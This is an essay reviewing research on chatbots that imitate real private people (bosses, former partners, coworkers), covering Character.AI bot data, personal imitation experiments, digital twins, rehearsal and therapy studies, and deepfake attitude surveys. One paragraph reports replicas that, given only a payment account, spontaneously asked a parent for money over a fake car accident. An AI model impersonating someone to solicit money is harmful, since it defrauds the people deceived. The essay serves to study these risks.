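Character.AI, which hosted the Crecente and Setzer bots, is the most promising source of numbers because its users publish so much of what they make. Between April and August 2025, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5,761,412 of its chatbots, by 337,863 creators, for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. They then analysed 2,468 in detail, made up of 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000 in English.

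Most of these bots set up stories, often romantic ones, rather than offering productivity help or companionship in the usual sense. About 63% of the popular bots and 51% of the random sample established or suggested an intimate relationship with the user. Among the popular bots, 26% involved an imbalance of power, such as a boss and an employee, and 22% involved violence or abuse. Many of the bots were mobsters, which the paper's title refers to.

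People clearly want to role-play with bosses, bullies and boyfriends. The study recorded the kind of relationship each bot offered, the character's gender, age, ethnicity and sexuality, and whether the character came from an existing book, film or game. These categories don't distinguish an invented manager from a copy of a real one, so the study does not establish whether any of the characters is based on the user's own boss.

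Adding such a category would be difficult. A researcher can recognize Elon Musk or a pop star from a description. But a bot called Jake who sits behind the user in chemistry could be invented or based on a real boy, and the text may be the same in both cases. The real boy's classmates could recognize him, but a researcher coding the data may have no way to tell.

Kieserman and colleagues also studied what creators wrote and not the conversations themselves, in which someone can open a generic "strict boss" bot and supply their real manager's name in the first message. The sample excludes private bots, which seem especially likely to include copies of former partners. Some of the Reddit posts in the study suggest that such uses may occur. One user described replaying situations that had triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt. These situations presumably involved real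 people, though the post does not say that the user recreated any of them.

The study found that a creator on Character.AI has to supply only a name and a greeting, and that new bots are public unless the creator changes the setting. A user who makes a copy of a neighbour for private amusement can therefore publish it just by leaving the default in place. The service screened descriptions for forbidden keywords, but inconsistently. The researchers reported a bot described as a "pedophile" and found it still online several months later. Even a consistent keyword filter would protect private individuals poorly, because their names look like anybody else's.

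Even an obscure public bot can attract some use. The median bot in the random sample had received two upvotes and 796 messages or replies. That activity could have come from hundreds of visitors or from the creator alone, so the count doesn't measure the size of the audience.

Neither this study nor the COLLEAGUE.SKILL counts measure how often people imitate real private individuals. The total number of bots is also uncertain. Kieserman and colleagues put it at 18 million, while Futurism reported more than 100 million. At the lower figure, if one bot in a thousand copied a private individual, 18,000 bots would do so, but a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

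## Experiments on how closely a model can imitate one person

Researchers can measure how closely a replica resembles the person it copies. Some experiments ask people who know that person to tell the two apart. Others ask the replica and the person the same questions and compare their answers. A replica can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### The Personal Imitation Game

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In November 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues presented a harder version, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to pass for one particular person whom the judge knows.

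Each round has three players. The *target* chats naturally, and the *impersonator* pretends to be the target. The *interrogator* talks to both in one chat room, where they are labeled only X and Y, and has ten minutes to decide which is the target. All three discuss an invented emergency, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules ban personal questions unrelated to the emergency, because a question like "What did you give me for my birthday?" would immediately identify the target.

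The researchers first ran the game with humans in all three roles, using ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Interrogators identified the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 56.7%. Random guessing would get 15 right on average, and would differ from that by two or more about 58% of the time, so the study does not show that people can recognize a friend under these rules. Yet interrogators who chose wrongly reported 72% confidence on average.

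When players explained how they had judged each other, they mostly mentioned word choice, typing habits such as emojis and typos, and how diligent or outgoing someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. This suggests that imitating someone's manner well could do much to convince people, although a conversation about an elephant gives people few chances to reveal their values.

The team then built a replica of the paper's lead author. Its main source was an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. He also wrote a 2,400-word autobiography, took a personality test and described his own writing habits. Before each reply, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the 50 most relevant passages through retrieval, along with the other material. The team did not fine-tune the model.

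Twenty of the author's friends played in pairs, without knowing that an AI was involved. In the first stage, the system took the author's place while one friend impersonated him, and the other friend had to decide which was the author. The interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Later, each friend chatted with both the system and the real author, and 13 of the 20 correctly identified the author.

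There were too few rounds to conclude that the system imitates the author better than his friends do but not as well as he plays himself. A fair coin tossed ten times gives a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3, in either direction, about 34% of the time. For twenty tosses and a split of 13 to 7, the figure is 26%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%, which would have required 9 rounds out of 10 or 15 out of 20.

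These results also do not show that the friends were guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from 43% to 82%, so the friends could have been unable to recognize the author or able to recognize him four times in five. The comparison was also uneven, because the author had to keep up two chats at once while each copy of the system handled one, and his friends had already read some of the system's messages in the first round.

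The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Many thought the system overdid the author's style. One noticed that it had used "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. Another objected that it said "let's gooooo" too early, because the author usually saves that for the end of a conversation. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back, though the real author would have.

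The system seldom invented facts about the author's life, but it rarely used the real ones either. When the author mentioned New Orleans, a friend recognized it as the place they had gone for a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange but did not respond to it. Some of these faults may come from its instructions to stay on topic. It also repeated itself, despite instructions not to. Even so, when the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

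### Why strangers are easier to fool

The two closest earlier experiments tested replicas differently. In IMPersona, by Shi and colleagues, 114 participants each had three-minute chats with one partner at a time, either someone they knew or a replica of that person, and had to say whether the partner was a human or an AI. The study covered 12 imitated people and more than 1,000 conversations.

In IMPersona, the best replica was a small model fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a memory of their life. It passed as human in 44% of its conversations, while the best replica that used a prompt instead of fine-tuning passed in 25%. The 44% should be compared with the 71% for the real people, whom participants mistook for an AI nearly three times in ten despite knowing them. In the Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator must choose between two players, so a perfect replica would win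 half the time. The system's 35% against the real author is therefore not directly comparable with IMPersona's 44%.

The prompted replicas in IMPersona tended to be too polished and too enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned ones sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Asking "Are you AI?" did not expose the replicas, but asking about the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment did. A model with web search can now look up a halftime show, but it still cannot find out where a private individual is at a given moment.

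Participants who often texted the real person were better at spotting the replica, while siblings and close friends who rarely texted them struggled. Knowing how someone writes, rather than being close to them, seems to protect people against a text-based imitation.

Guo and colleagues compared friends and strangers as judges in their Individual Turing Test. Judges read a question and six replies, one from the real volunteer and five from different replicas, and ranked the replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written each. They did not converse with the volunteer or the replicas. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who received a short profile covering the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

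The friends ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any other. The strangers preferred one replica's replies to the volunteer's, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. One question asked whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities because of the people you meet there. The replica the strangers preferred answered that it leaned toward big cities but sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. Many people would give that answer, and the friends ranked it last of the six.

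This example suggests why strangers are easier to fool. A bland, balanced reply can sound human and fit the profile, which is all a stranger can check, but a friend can compare it with the person they remember. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) draws the same theoretical distinction between likeness to a particular person and likeness to people in general, and treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different measuring instruments. The evidence from Guo and colleagues is thin, with one volunteer and twelve judges, but the gap between the two groups was large.

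This means that even a poor replica may satisfy the public bot's visitors, since most of them have never met the neighbor. The users in the salary talk and rebuilt ex cases know the person well and should be harder to convince. However, the judges in these experiments were looking for an impostor, and Wellyanto and colleagues expect a replica to pass more easily in everyday use, where people tend to assume that others are who they claim to be. None of the three experiments tested anyone like the user who has rebuilt an ex, who knows that the replica is artificial but may badly want it to be accurate.

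All three used models that are now old, but newer models have not obviously solved the problem of style, at least with simple prompts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six recent models samples of writing by 100 Amazon reviewers and used authorship-detection software to judge the imitations. Most models fell short. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it had copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. A replica that copied private messages in this way would sound authentic because it would be using the person's own words, in a conversation that person never had.

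### Predicting what someone would answer

Other experiments test whether a model can give the answers that a particular person would give, regardless of tone. Researchers call a model used this way a *digital twin*. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created each twin by giving a model one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, put the same questions to their twins, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

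They measured success in two main ways. *Accuracy* is how close a twin's answer comes to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. On average the twins scored 0.748. A model that knew only 14 demographic facts about the person, such as age, income and religion, scored 0.746, so the hundreds of additional answers given to the twins made almost no difference to accuracy. A model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

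*Correlation* measures whether the twins differ from one another in the way that the people do. Suppose one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 and another rates theirs at 4. If their twins answer 3 and 5, each is wrong by a point, but they put the two people in the right order. If both twins answer 3, each is still wrong by a point, but they also miss the difference between the people. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for models that had only the demographic facts. The detailed personal data did help here, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak, since it means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among the people.

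The twins also erred in consistent ways. Their answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They showed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, more knowledge and more rationality than those people's own answers. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, describes the stereotyping as answering like an average woman rather than an individual one.

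Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. In the version revised in November 2026, the researchers gave the transcripts to Claude Opus 5.5 and had it predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. Claude Opus 5.5 is far newer than the model Peng and colleagues used for most of their results.

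| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview summarized without the person's own wording | 68.7% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because a twin cannot reasonably be expected to match all of someone's answers if that person changes a fifth of them within two weeks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes more generally that noise in human answers limits how closely any twin can match them. By this standard, 72.8% is impressive. The simulations that used both interviews and surveys also agreed with the real person more often than with a model that knew nothing about that person, which reverses one of the faults that Peng and colleagues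 had found.

In five economic games played for real money, however, where participants made decisions such as how much to share with a stranger, simulations based on interviews and surveys were no more accurate than those based on demographics. None of them was more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture how people see themselves without showing how they act when something is at stake.

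The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they look. A model given some of a person's opinions can predict others, especially on related subjects. Its predictions about unfamiliar situations, which made up much of Peng and colleagues' test, are much less accurate. Newer models may do better, though Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found no great improvement.

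### Style and prediction come apart

The fourth row of the table is the clearest evidence that sounding like someone and predicting their answers are different abilities. Park and colleagues had a model reduce each interview to bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the person's way of speaking. When a model used these bullet points instead of the full interviews, its accuracy in predicting people's survey answers fell by less than a percentage point.

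A model can also sound more like someone while making less sense. In *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts*, Tanzer, Ahdritz and Melas-Kyriazi (2024) trained models on nine years of chat between two of them. One of the two then rated the simulated conversations from 0 to 6 for coherence and, separately, for likeness to the pair. GPT-4 Turbo, given only a recent stretch of the chat, scored 5.3 for coherence and 1.8 for likeness, while a smaller model fine-tuned on the archive scored 3.9 and 4.4. The fine-tuned models also sometimes confused the two friends' lives. For example, one friend would talk about having a sister when only the other had one.

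This is because almost every message a person sends shows their style, so an archive contains thousands of examples of it. A particular decision may appear once or not at all. For example, an ex's old messages don't show how they would react to an apology they have never received. The model has to infer the reaction from other information about the ex and from what people generally say, and it can phrase its guess in the ex's voice whether or not the guess is right.

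Even a long interview leaves much for a model to infer. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. The model still had to answer the remaining half or so without that basis.

Prediction experiments have so far relied mostly on interviews and surveys that people completed for researchers. The experiments with private messages tested whether a replica was recognizable. None of these studies shows how well a replica made from someone's messages predicts that person's decisions, which many users of a replica of an ex would most like to know.

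### What this means for the absent party

A replica can sound like the person and still say something false, and the resemblance may make the false statement harder to doubt. Suppose the user asks the replica of their ex whether the ex regrets leaving. The archive might contain no answer, because the ex never discussed it with the user. The replica can still say yes, with the ex's nicknames and spelling. The user knows that a model wrote the reply but may still treat it as evidence of what the ex feels, and call or blame them because of it.

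None of these experiments measured how often users make that mistake. People also imagine what an ex would say without AI, and they are often wrong, but they usually know they are imagining it. A replica's answer comes from outside the user's own head, in a familiar voice, and supposedly draws on years of real messages, so users can more easily mistake it for something they have learned about the ex.

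The errors are unlikely to cancel out. If a simulated boss shares the faults of Peng and colleagues' twins, it will be better informed and more rational than the real one. If it resembles Wellyanto and colleagues' system, it will also be slow to push back. Such errors may make rehearsal less useful, and they also misrepresent the boss, if only to one employee. In the sexual scene, a simulated coworker's enthusiasm is no evidence about the real coworker, even if the model imitates her jokes accurately.

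The source material also introduces errors. Wellyanto and colleagues found that an early version of their system was polite and reserved when it drew only on the author's family messages, and aggressively flirty when it drew only on his Tinder messages. A replica of a user's ex, built from the ex's messages to that user, would presumably reproduce how the ex behaved with the user at that time. Guo and colleagues found that adding older messages improved their replica's word-level similarity to the volunteer until the history reached about eight years, when the benefit leveled off and then slightly reversed. A person can change a great deal in eight years, and a user who has lost contact with them has no newer messages to add.

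Making replicas more accurate would reduce some of these errors, but it generally requires more information about the person. Participants in Park and colleagues' study provided that information voluntarily and received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A user who wants a better replica of an ex or a coworker has to gather the information without that person's help. The replica could then produce less false information about the person, but creating it could invade their privacy more.

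Impersonation also creates a risk of fraud. Many of the models that Shi and colleagues tested refused a direct instruction to seek money while posing as someone. But when the researchers only supplied a payment account, the models asked for money without being told to. In one example, a replica told a parent about a car accident and asked for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. An imperfect imitation could still succeed at this, because it only has to convince the parent until they pay.

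### Who agreed to the experiments

Most of the people imitated in these studies had agreed to take part, and some were the researchers themselves. The exceptions were 100 Amazon reviewers, whose texts Gupta and Ishihara took from an existing collection. Cooperation also improved the replicas, which people can't correct if they don't know about them. In the Personal Imitation Game, the author wrote his own life story and explained that "ok2", which the model had been treating as a typo, was Indonesian slang.

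Unlike Shi and colleagues, Wellyanto and colleagues did not have explicit consent from the 2,949 people who appeared in the author's message archive, among them friends, colleagues and former partners. A university ethics board reviewed their work. Only the author saw the raw messages. He removed sensitive conversations by hand, and software replaced people's names before any text reached Google's services. A moderator watched every game and could stop it if the system revealed something about a third party, which never happened. The team destroyed the processed messages when the study ended.

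These precautions protected people who appeared in the archive only because they had talked to the author. When a user asks a model to imitate an ex, the ex has not consented either, but the model needs the ex's words and history for the imitation. The user can now search such an archive with a plugin, and no ethics board will ask them to delete it afterwards.

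## Studies of whether talking to a simulated person helps the user

An inaccurate replica can still be useful. Someone preparing for a pay meeting may gain more from having to answer an objection than from hearing it in the boss's exact words. The best evidence that simulated conversations help comes from research on conflict training and psychotherapy. In most of these studies, the simulated person was invented, imagined by the client or played by a therapist.

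### Practising a hard conversation

In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a system that lets a user argue with a simulated opponent, such as a boss in a dispute over a promotion. The system uses a theory that classifies what people say in a conflict by strategy. "Power" means threats, "rights" means appeals to rules or fairness, and "interests" means discussing what each side needs. According to the theory, people should focus on interests, because threats and appeals to rules tend to provoke more of the same.

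Before each reply, GPT-4 chooses a strategy for the opponent, then writes a message using it. It also keeps a score of how likely the conflict is to escalate. The opponent starts angry and gives way only after the user has tried several times to cooperate. The user can see other messages they might have sent and preview the opponent's reply to each.

Without these extra steps, GPT-4 made a poor opponent. Two of the researchers blindly ranked replies from four versions of the system, and the plainly prompted model came last. It became agreeable within a few messages, even when the user had done nothing to resolve the conflict. Anyone who simply asks a chatbot to play their boss is using something like that version, though probably with a much newer model.

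Shaikh and colleagues tested the full system on 40 people recruited online. Everyone received a four-minute video and a written summary of the strategies, and half also practised with Rehearsal on three stock disputes. Training lasted at most 25 minutes. Each participant then argued a new dispute by text with a researcher who did not know which participants had practised. Over ten turns, people who had practised appealed to interests 3.0 times on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. They made 2.9 proposals, compared with 1.5, and used power 1.0 times, compared with 2.9.

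Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Calculated from the study's test statistics, *d* is about 1.2 for interests and 1.1 for proposals, which is very large for less than half an hour of training. For power it is about 0.7, but that result is less certain because the researchers compared eight strategies, and it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

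The test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts. It also measured what people said, not whether they got what they wanted. The control group did not practise at all, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the opponent and how much from the feedback. Practice did not help everyone. One participant who had practised hardly used the recommended strategy, explaining that the other person had been rude and "I did not want them to get their way."

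Several 2026 trials test ways to improve this kind of practice but provide less evidence about whether it works. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 2,904 conversations in which people tried to comfort a model playing someone in trouble. Some participants got no feedback, while others got short videos from a human coach, an AI coach, or both. All four groups practised with the model, so comparing them measures the value of the coaching rather than the role-play. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) likewise compares the activities that 25 psychotherapy students did after each practice session over five weeks.

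*FaciliTrain* (2026) reports a controlled pilot of a voice-based system for people learning to lead group discussions. Learners who received AI feedback picked up the techniques about as well as those assigned to self-practice. A pilot can easily miss a real difference, but this result is a reason not to assume that feedback caused most of the benefit in Rehearsal.

There is fairly good evidence that practicing the salary talk helps more than reading advice, at least for an hour or so. There is much less evidence about whether it helps more in the actual meeting.

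### Therapy with a stand-in for a real person

Therapists asked clients to talk to absent people long before chatbots existed. In empty-chair work, the client speaks to an empty chair as if a parent, former partner or abuser were sitting in it, and may then switch chairs and answer as that person. Nobody asks the absent person for permission. The client supplies all of that person's words, so the exercise requires no messages or photos and produces no replica.

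*Experiential therapies including Chairwork* (Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás, 2026) reviewed 22 randomized trials of treatments that use chairs in this way or to stage a dialogue between parts of the client's own mind. Two of the trials, with 34 and 46 clients, concerned lasting hurt caused by someone important to the client. In both, clients who used the empty chair improved significantly more than those who attended classes about such hurt. In the smaller trial, the gains largely held a year later.

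The advantage mostly disappears when chair work is compared with other active treatments. Two small trials of treatments for lingering anger found no significant difference between those with chair work and cognitive therapy. In a trial with 45 survivors of childhood abuse, confronting the imagined abuser worked no better than exploring the memories with an empathic therapist, and 20% of the confrontation group dropped out, compared with 7% of the other group. A trial with 119 women who had lost their husbands in the Bosnian war was more favorable. Women who spoke to their husbands, imagined in an empty chair, improved moderately (*d* = 0.56), while those who talked about their husbands in a support group improved less (*d* = 0.34).

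Another trial in the review, of 32 young adults who were angry with their parents, suggests that talking to a stand-in has limits. Individual therapy of the kind that uses empty chairs reduced their anger about as much as family therapy did, but only family therapy made them less inclined to avoid closeness. A plausible reason is that a real parent, unlike an empty chair, can apologize or change, but the trial was tiny. The evidence as a whole is also weak, as Ottingerová and colleagues rated 14 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

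*Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022) describes a treatment that is much closer to talking to a replica. The patients were two women who had survived repeated sexual violence when young. Each woman sent in a photo of a man who had abused her, software animated it, and she talked to it over Zoom for up to 90 minutes. The man himself took no part, and a therapist in another room spoke as him in the therapist's own voice.

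One of the women, called Jill in the paper, had been assaulted by her boss at an after-school job, and he still worked nearby. Her score for empowerment in relation to him rose from 59 to 95 out of 110. Afterwards she went into the shop she had been avoiding, without fear. The other, Meg, had relapsed into post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after earlier treatment. A week after the session, her symptom score had fallen from 47 to 16, well below the usual cutoff of 33.

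These changes are striking, but the study had only two patients and no control group, and the last measurement was taken after a week. Both women had also recently been through an intensive eight-day treatment program, with a six-month follow-up before the deepfake session. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that supplied the technology. The article originally declared no conflict of interest, an error that van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues (2023) corrected in *Corrigendum*.

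AVATAR therapy has far better evidence but is a looser parallel, because the simulated character may not be a real person. It treats people, mostly with psychosis, who hear hostile voices. The patient designs a face and a sound for the main voice, and some patients choose the face of a devil. The therapist then speaks as this avatar through voice-changing software. At first the avatar says the kind of thing the voice says, and the patient practises standing up to it. *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018) describes how the avatar then becomes less hostile and concedes power.

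In that first full trial, the therapy did better than supportive counselling at 12 weeks. *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 345 people to usual care alone, usual care plus a brief course of about six sessions, or usual care plus an extended course of about twelve.

| Reduction in distress compared with usual care alone | After 16 weeks | After 28 weeks |
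|---|---|---|
| Brief course | *d* = 0.38 | *d* = 0.22, not significant |
| Extended course | *d* = 0.58 | *d* = 0.38, not significant |

The extended course still reduced how often people heard voices at 28 weeks (*d* = 0.43). *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life* used questionnaires that 200 of the participants answered during their daily routines, and it also found less distress in the extended group at 28 weeks. So the benefit probably lasts, though it may shrink. But fewer people completed the extended course (58%) than the brief one (82%).

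### What the therapist contributes

None of these trials compared the same dialogue with and without a therapist, so they don't measure how much the therapist adds. But their procedures show that much of the therapy happens outside the role-play. AVATAR therapy sessions lasted about 65 minutes, and the patient spoke with the avatar for only about ten of them. *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud* describes how therapist and patient talk before each dialogue to prepare for it and afterward to reflect on it. In the deepfake sessions, the patient could consult a second psychologist at any time.

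The therapist also controls what the character does. Van Minnen and colleagues told their therapist to make the character empathic and have him take the blame, and gave the therapist a manual with lines for this. When Jill asked why her boss had assaulted her when he knew she was vulnerable, the simulated boss called himself selfish and said it was not her fault. The real man might not have said this. The session seems to have helped partly because the imitation was inaccurate in a way that a clinician had chosen for Jill's benefit.

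A chatbot playing the same man could be too cruel or too agreeable. If a user built it from his messages, it might reproduce the contempt in them and hurt her again, which van Minnen and colleagues wanted to avoid by having a therapist play him. If it agreed with whatever she said, it might confirm a belief that a therapist would have questioned, such as that she should have told someone at the time. No psychologist would be there to notice if she got worse. The chatbot might also leave her expecting remorse from the real man, which is why van Minnen and colleagues say that patients who plan to confront the perpetrator in person need guidance afterwards.

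*Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* (May 2026) applies similar reasoning to grief. It would let a therapist show a patient a synthetic likeness of a dead relative only in research or specialist settings, with scripted messages, a time limit and rules for stopping. Even with these limits, it rates the remaining risk as moderate to high, based on judgment rather than measurement.

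A therapist may not be necessary to make simulated conversation safe. Rehearsal involved no therapist, and Garety and colleagues wrote that work would soon begin on AI systems able to conduct the avatar dialogues. Results from such a system would be more relevant to chatbots than any from the trials so far.

### Former partners

A chatbot can help people after a break-up without playing the ex. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), 254 adults filled in surveys, and a randomly assigned group of them also had one conversation, usually about 20 minutes long, with a chatbot called *overit*. The chatbot had the ex's first name but spoke as itself. It asked what had happened, picked out a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", and led the user through the evidence against it and other ways to see the break-up.

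A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who used the chatbot and by 3.7 among those who did not (*d* = 0.70). After about five weeks the gap had narrowed to 2.6 points (*d* = 0.26), mostly because the control group had caught up. About a third of participants missed the one-week follow-up. The control group had no conversation, so some of the effect may come from attention or from expecting to feel better. Still, the trial measured a benefit, and there is no such evidence for talking to a rebuilt ex.

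Menzel and colleagues designed the chatbot to challenge its users because ordinary models tend to validate what people tell them. A replica of an ex would also have to invent the ex's opinion to contradict a user who believes the break-up proved they were unlovable, and it might just as easily agree with the user.

People who look at a real ex's social media tend to be more distressed after the break-up. *Social media observation of ex-partners is associated with greater breakup distress* (Marshall, 2026) reports four studies with 762 people in total, and *Social media surveillance of ex-partners linked to worse breakup recovery* (Dolan, 2025) gives the details. Among 194 adults who had recently gone through a break-up, those who looked at their ex's Facebook page more often were more distressed at the time and six months later. In two diary studies, with 77 and 84 students, deliberately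 looking up an ex predicted more distress the next day.

People who are already struggling may be more likely to look at an ex's profile. The diaries make this explanation less likely, because the looking came before the distress, but they can't rule it out. Marshall also ran an experiment in which 407 people imagined looking at their ex's Facebook profile, looking at an acquaintance's profile, or seeing their ex at school or work. Those who imagined looking at the ex's profile felt the most jealous.

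In that experiment, merely picturing the ex did not produce the same jealousy, so much of the pain may come from what a profile reveals, such as a new partner. A replica built from old messages reveals nothing new, so it may hurt less. But it could still cause distress, because the user has to seek it out deliberately, as people do when they look up an ex, and it replies, which a profile does not.

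In-person contact may also slow recovery. *Contact With an Ex-Partner Is Associated With Psychological Distress After Marital Separation* followed 122 recently separated adults for five months, using a device that recorded snippets of their daily lives. People who saw their ex more often were more distressed two months later, though not reliably more distressed at the time. Here too the cause is uncertain, because people who find it hardest to let go may arrange more meetings. Real contact also involves arguments and practical matters that talking to a replica doesn't.

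These are analogies, and direct evidence is hard to find. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no studies of replicas of former partners. The remaining evidence is the one satisfied user in the press coverage and a psychotherapist's warning about prolonged grief. The warning fits the findings on monitoring and contact, but it is a professional opinion.

Research on simulating the dead offers little more evidence. *The Sound of Grief* reports no known scientific literature even on listening to recordings of a dead person's voice. It draws on Reddit, where some people found old voicemails comforting and others found them too painful. The paper also points out that a recording contains something the person really said, while an AI imitation's words are chosen by a relative or generated by a program. The same is true of a replica of a living ex, though the user could still ask the ex directly.

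### Whether it has to be that person

None of the studies above compares a character based on someone in the user's life with an invented one. This comparison matters because if an invented difficult boss helps just as much, the user loses nothing by not simulating their real one.

Rehearsal offers the best indirect evidence that a generic character is enough. Its participants practised with generic characters and then did better against a stranger in a dispute they had never seen, so what they learned carried over to a new opponent. The system also let users enter conflicts from their own lives, but the experiment didn't test this. Someone who freezes in front of a particular manager may need to get used to that manager, and a test against a stranger in a chat room can't measure whether they have.

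Some detail about the character probably helps. Shaikh and colleagues warn that a model told only to play a "boss" will probably fall back on a stereotype, and they recommend spelling out the character's traits. A user can do this without giving a name or uploading an email, for example by asking for a blunt boss who likes figures and will say the budget is frozen. A model usually knows nothing about a private individual, so the name adds no information it could use to play the part. At most, the name makes the scene feel more real to the user.

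How real the simulation feels may matter more in therapy. Both women in the deepfake study had already worked with photos of their abusers in earlier treatment, and both described the conversation with the moving face as more real. This is the strongest hint that the likeness of a specific person can add something, but it rests on the impressions of two patients. Only the face was specific to the abuser, since the voice was the therapist's and the remorse came from a manual.

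AVATAR therapy suggests that a simulation can help without being a close likeness. Its therapists consider a 70% match good and avoid pressing patients for a perfect one. The treatment also worked about equally well whether or not the patient experienced the voice as a fully formed character, although Garety and colleagues did not test whether a closer match improved results.

A useful experiment would have people with an upcoming pay meeting practise with either an invented boss, a boss they described but did not name, or a replica built from their real boss's messages. The researchers would then have to find out how the actual meetings went. If the replica group did no better than the others, there would be little reason to use the messages.

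A generic character can't replace a simulated ex, because the user wants that particular person. The alternative is a conversation about the ex, like the one Menzel and colleagues tested. That may well be better for the user, but many people who upload years of messages will not want it.

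## Surveys of what people accept

A simulated boss or ex can help the user and still upset the person it imitates. Several surveys come close to asking people how they would feel about being imitated. Nearly all of them concern fake images and videos, mostly sexual ones, so they are only indirect evidence about the four requests.

### Making, sharing and viewing sexual deepfakes

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, in May and June 2023. Respondents first read that AI can make a person appear to be in a pornographic video by swapping in their face. Only 28% already knew at least a little about this. They then rated a list of acts from -2 (definitely should be legal) to 2 (definitely should be criminal).

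On balance, respondents thought that such behavior should be criminal, but they judged some acts much more harshly than others.

| Rated more deserving of criminalization | Rated less deserving | Difference in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a sexual deepfake | Viewing one | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Filming or photographing someone without consent | Making a sexual deepfake | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Paying someone to make a sexual deepfake | Making one yourself | 0.33 | 0.36 |
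| Posting real sexual content without consent | Sharing a sexual deepfake | 0.27 | 0.30 |

These comparisons all concern ordinary people, though the ratings for celebrities were almost the same. Viewing had the lowest average rating of any act. Women judged viewing more harshly than men did, by 0.57 points when the video showed an ordinary person.

Umbach and colleagues also asked how far respondents agreed that "People shouldn't get upset if someone creates a digitally altered video" of them without permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, the average was below 2 in every country. This question is closer to private role-play than the ones about crime, because it concerns the feelings of the person depicted and mentions creating the video but not sharing it. But its example was fake pornography, so the answers are weak evidence about milder content.

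*Violation of my body* (Brigham and colleagues, 2024) asked 315 people in the United States about imagined deepfakes of themselves, made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed the creation of such content and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it showed a sexual act. Some were more accepting of people who only sought it out. The sample was much smaller than Umbach and colleagues', but these respondents had to imagine being the person depicted.

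Both surveys found more tolerance for looking at a deepfake than for making or sharing one. That does little to excuse the user in the sexual scene. Someone can come across a deepfake they didn't make, but the erotic text about the coworker doesn't exist until the user asks for it, so the user is both maker and audience. Having a model write the text resembles paying someone to make a deepfake, but the harsh judgment of payment may not carry over. Umbach and colleagues suggest that people may judge payment harshly because going to such lengths looks malicious, and asking a chatbot takes almost no effort.

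PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies* describes a study of 364 people in the United Kingdom that compared sexual deepfakes made solely for personal use with ones that the maker shared. Umbach and colleagues, summarizing this research, write that people saw greater harm in the shared ones. Most people therefore probably object less to a sexual imitation that is kept private, but this does not show that they find it harmless.

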